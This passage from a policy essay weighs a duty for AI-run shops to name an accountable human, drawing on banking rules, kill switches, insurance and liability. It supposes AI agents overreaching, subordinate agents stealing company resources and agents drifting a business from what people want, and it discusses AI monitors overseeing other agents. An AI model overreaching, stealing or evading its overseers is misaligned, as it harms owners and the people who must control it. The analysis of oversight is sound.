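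A British case gives some idea of what "reasonable steps" means for someone who depends on a supplier. In 2018, TSB Bank moved its customers to a new IT platform, which failed immediately and disrupted all its branches. Its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had told the board that the main supplier was ready. The PRA found that he had not first made sure the bank obtained enough assurance from the supplier, and fined him £81,620.

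By that standard, the shop's director would need to ask the software company how it had tested the agent and what had changed since, but would not need to understand how a language model works. A small shop has less power than a large bank to insist on answers, and may only get a link to a help page. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the makers of the tools an agent uses, such as payment or email software, often fall outside the Act's main categories, so getting information from them depends on contracts. They suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool what companies already report under the Act, and that regulators get an ongoing view of how agents behave. The accountable person could use some of that information too.

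Share trading offers the closest model for the power to intervene. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can cancel all their orders at once. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's automatic controls blocked $255 billion, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of the rest before the trader cancelled the order. Cancelling prevented most of the remaining sales, but only because the error was large enough to notice quickly.

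In the example shop, the accountable person would need controls that don't depend on the agents. They would hold the main credentials for the bank account, website and agent software, and the agents would hold limited ones that the person could cancel. Typing an instruction into a chat window would be a poor substitute, as the Wall Street Journal's vending machine showed. The person should also be able to stop new sales while letting the shop ship orders that customers have already paid for.

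### Personal liability and insurance

Penalties under the Senior Managers Regime are rare. Between January 2022 and late 2024, the FCA closed 28 investigations of senior managers without formal action, and two others ended in a fine or public censure. Hickman and Brener's interviewees disagreed about whether this was a failure, since the rules might work by preventing misconduct. Their later article, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), concludes that the lack of enforcement matters little except as a signal.

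This may not hold for shops. Banks deal with their supervisors all the time, and the PRA describes its approach as led by supervision rather than enforcement, but an AI-run retailer might never meet an official. If penalties were equally rare in retail, the retailer's accountable person would have much less reason to worry than a banker does.

Personal fines also do not compensate anyone. Abarca's fine was less than 0.2% of the £48.65 million that regulators fined TSB, and the bank separately paid customers £32.7 million. The redrafted duty therefore relies on personal liability to encourage care and on insurance to pay victims. EU law already requires drivers to insure against harm to others. An insurer could charge an AI-run shop more if nobody read the shop's reports. But insurance can make people less careful, and insurers have few past claims from AI-run shops to base prices on.

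### The example shop under the redrafted duty

| Variant | What the shop must do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| EU company with one director | Register the director or another competent person, who oversees all eight activities | The person ignores the reports |
| Company outside the EU | Register an accountable person anywhere, and a representative in the EU | The shop ignores the rule, and nobody can block its sales |
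| Company with no human involved | Find a person willing to take the role, or stop trading | It names someone who does nothing |

The EU company would face the smallest change. Its director already has legal power over the business and would mainly need to organise reports, credentials and insurance. Handing parcels to a delivery company would no longer take the shop outside the rules.

The Singapore company would have someone in the EU with more power than an authorised representative has under the AI Act. The Senior Managers Regime similarly covers the British branches of foreign firms. But an online shop, unlike a branch, may have no premises or licence to lose. The rule would depend on marketplaces, payment firms and delivery companies refusing to serve unregistered shops.

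Arbel and colleagues compare identifying the human behind an AI's actions to "know your customer" rules, which require banks to verify their customers' identities. Payment firms already run such checks and could also look for an accountable person. This would reach far more businesses than inspectors could visit, although a shop that accepted only cryptocurrency might escape these checks.

The company with no human involved could not comply as it stands, because an AI agent cannot accept the role of accountable person. If a company's accountable person died or resigned, the company would need time to find another. Delaware's draft bill gives owners 30 days to replace a missing AI manager, and the redrafted duty could allow the same period to replace a missing human. After that, payment firms would have to freeze the company's account except for refunds and wages. The same rule would also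 cover a shop that kept trading after its owner vanished.

### Blaming someone who had no control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, blaming that person protects the technology and the companies behind it.

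A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 illustrates the danger. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been distracted by her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

An accountable-human mandate could easily repeat this. Overseers in the experiments missed many errors even when trying to catch them, so a law that punished every miss would punish people for ordinary human limits. To avoid this, the redrafted duty requires only reasonable steps, such as reading reports, setting limits and acting on warnings. It could also give the person a complete defence if the owner withheld information or credentials, and make the owner liable instead.

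Baum and colleagues' idea of answerability without fault could also reduce the problem. The law could require the accountable person to give the authorities and anyone affected, such as a courier, an explanation of any serious harm, but penalize that person only for neglect.

Elish's objection is decisive against a rule that requires only a named person to punish. It is weaker, but still applies, against a rule that also guarantees that person information and power. A director who receives good reports may still not understand why the agents behave as they do, and courts would have to decide how much understanding is enough to make blame fair.

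### People who lend their names

Businesses could hire someone to fill the role only on paper. In the 1990s, residents of Sark, a Channel Island with a population of a few hundred, held thousands of directorships in companies they did not run. An AI agent could recruit people online to do the same, and some would presumably agree to it for €100 a month.

A limit on how many businesses one person can take on would help. Reviewing the shop's 100 largest actions took 50 minutes a day, so a full-time accountable person could look after nine such shops. A searchable register would make it easy to find someone listed for 400. Authorities could also ask a sample of accountable people to log in and suspend an agent while an official watched, which would quickly expose anyone who had never received the credentials.

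Serious liability might deter name-lenders, but it could also deter competent people. Hickman and Brener found that the Senior Managers Regime had little general effect on recruitment, and their interviewees did not confirm reports that candidates demanded "danger money". But senior bankers are well paid, so this is weak evidence about who would accept the risk for a small online shop.

### The cost to small firms

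Suppose a part-time accountable person costs €18,000 a year. That is 0.9% of turnover for a shop that sells €2 million of goods, but 9% for one that sells €200,000. An owner could take the role unpaid, but it would still take time, and saving time is much of the reason to let AI run a business.

British experience suggests that paperwork accounts for a good part of the burden. The UK government and its regulators want to halve the burden of the Senior Managers Regime while keeping individual accountability. They plan to let firms appoint some managers without prior approval, though those managers would have the same responsibilities. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), the bill to remove the more prescriptive requirements had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by July.

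A light version for small shops might consist of a register entry, a standard monthly report and an insurance policy. If software companies built the report into their agents, each shop would pay little for it. The burden would be greatest for companies that hoped to run thousands of AI shops with hardly any staff. An inattentive owner could also do the most damage at those companies, so the heavier burden on them is arguably intended.

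### Businesses that move abroad

A strict EU rule could push companies to register elsewhere, possibly in Delaware or Argentina if those places permit AI managers. Applying the duty to everyone who trades in the EU would remove much of the incentive to leave, since companies that still wanted European customers would have to comply wherever they were registered. But the EU would find it hard to supervise what happened abroad, and some companies might give up on European customers.

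An international agreement would help. On 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. It would have four parts:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
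- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards for the G20 to discuss. Burnham worries most about AI that improves itself without human direction, so most of the plan concerns the laboratories that build advanced models. The promise that people can step in could apply equally to an AI-run shop, but the plan does not specify who those people would be or what would happen to them if they failed.

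Agreement on anything more specific may be difficult. Argentina belongs to the G20, and its government wants to allow companies run entirely by AI. The government could perhaps sign a general principle of human control, since its bill still requires a human representative for some purposes. It would find it harder to accept a common rule on what that human must know and be able to do.

### Whether AI would oversee better than people

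An AI monitor could read all 2,000 of the shop's daily actions without getting tired, and could compare thousands of courier scores in seconds and find a pattern that a human would miss. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI managers of their proposed A-corps to audit subordinate agents regularly, because a disloyal one could waste or steal the company's resources. If such monitors work well, requiring a human to do the same job would make AI-run businesses slower without making them safer.

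The evidence so far is mixed. In Yan's experiment, people who decided only on the actions an AI model passed to them blocked nearly as much overreach as people who decided on every action. But Anthropic's AI "chief executive" shared many blind spots with the shopkeeper it supervised. The AI Security Institute's doubts about current safety methods are also a reason not to rely on one AI system to control another.

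The redrafted duty would let the accountable person use AI monitors and would probably work badly without them. Software would search the logs, and the person would decide what to do about the results. This division makes sense even if monitors become much better than people at finding unusual behaviour, because whether a change is welcome depends on what people want from the business. For example, if a monitor reported that late fees had overtaken shoe sales, the owner might welcome the change.

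That reply creates a problem for supporters of a mandate. If the monitor does all the detection, the human contributes only judgement and accountability, and depends on the monitor for all their information. Better AI would then strengthen the case for requiring a good monitor and weaken the case for requiring a person to spend hours on oversight.

### The case for leaving the Act narrow

Opponents of a general duty can point out that the example shop is already liable under contract and consumer law. These rules cover all eight of its activities without a list of high-risk uses. They also leave harmless businesses alone, whereas a mandate would make every AI-run shop pay for oversight up front, even though most would never cause harm.

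There is also little recorded harm to justify a new duty. The published trials of AI-run businesses mainly lost their owners money and irritated some officials. By waiting, lawmakers would learn what goes wrong, and after December 2027 the high-risk duties will provide some evidence about overseers. The authorities that would enforce a wider rule are struggling to prepare for the existing one.

The AI Act may also be the wrong place for such a duty, because its approach comes from product safety and the problem is how a business is run. Gardhouse and colleagues recommend that regulators of agents turn to existing fields such as contract law, tort law (the law on compensation for wrongs) and financial regulation. They also note that the Act gives individuals no right to sue for breaches, so harmed people must already rely on other laws for compensation.

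General liability works best when the company is solvent and the victim knows about the harm and can prove it. A shell company with €5,000 that causes €200,000 of damage can pay only 2.5% of the claim, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to make it careful. A courier may be unable to show why an AI agent dropped him, and the EU has withdrawn the proposed directive that would have helped with proof. If a shop overcharges 100,000 customers by €1 each, none of them has much reason to sue.

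Compulsory insurance, with easier access to evidence and collective lawsuits, could fix a good deal of this without requiring anyone to oversee the agents. It is a serious alternative to an accountable-human mandate, because victims would be compensated and insurers would have a reason to demand safeguards, possibly including a human with a stop button. But an insurer bases premiums on the claims it may have to pay, so the shop's premium would stay the same if its agents gradually turned it into a business that nobody wanted, as long as they gave no one grounds to sue.
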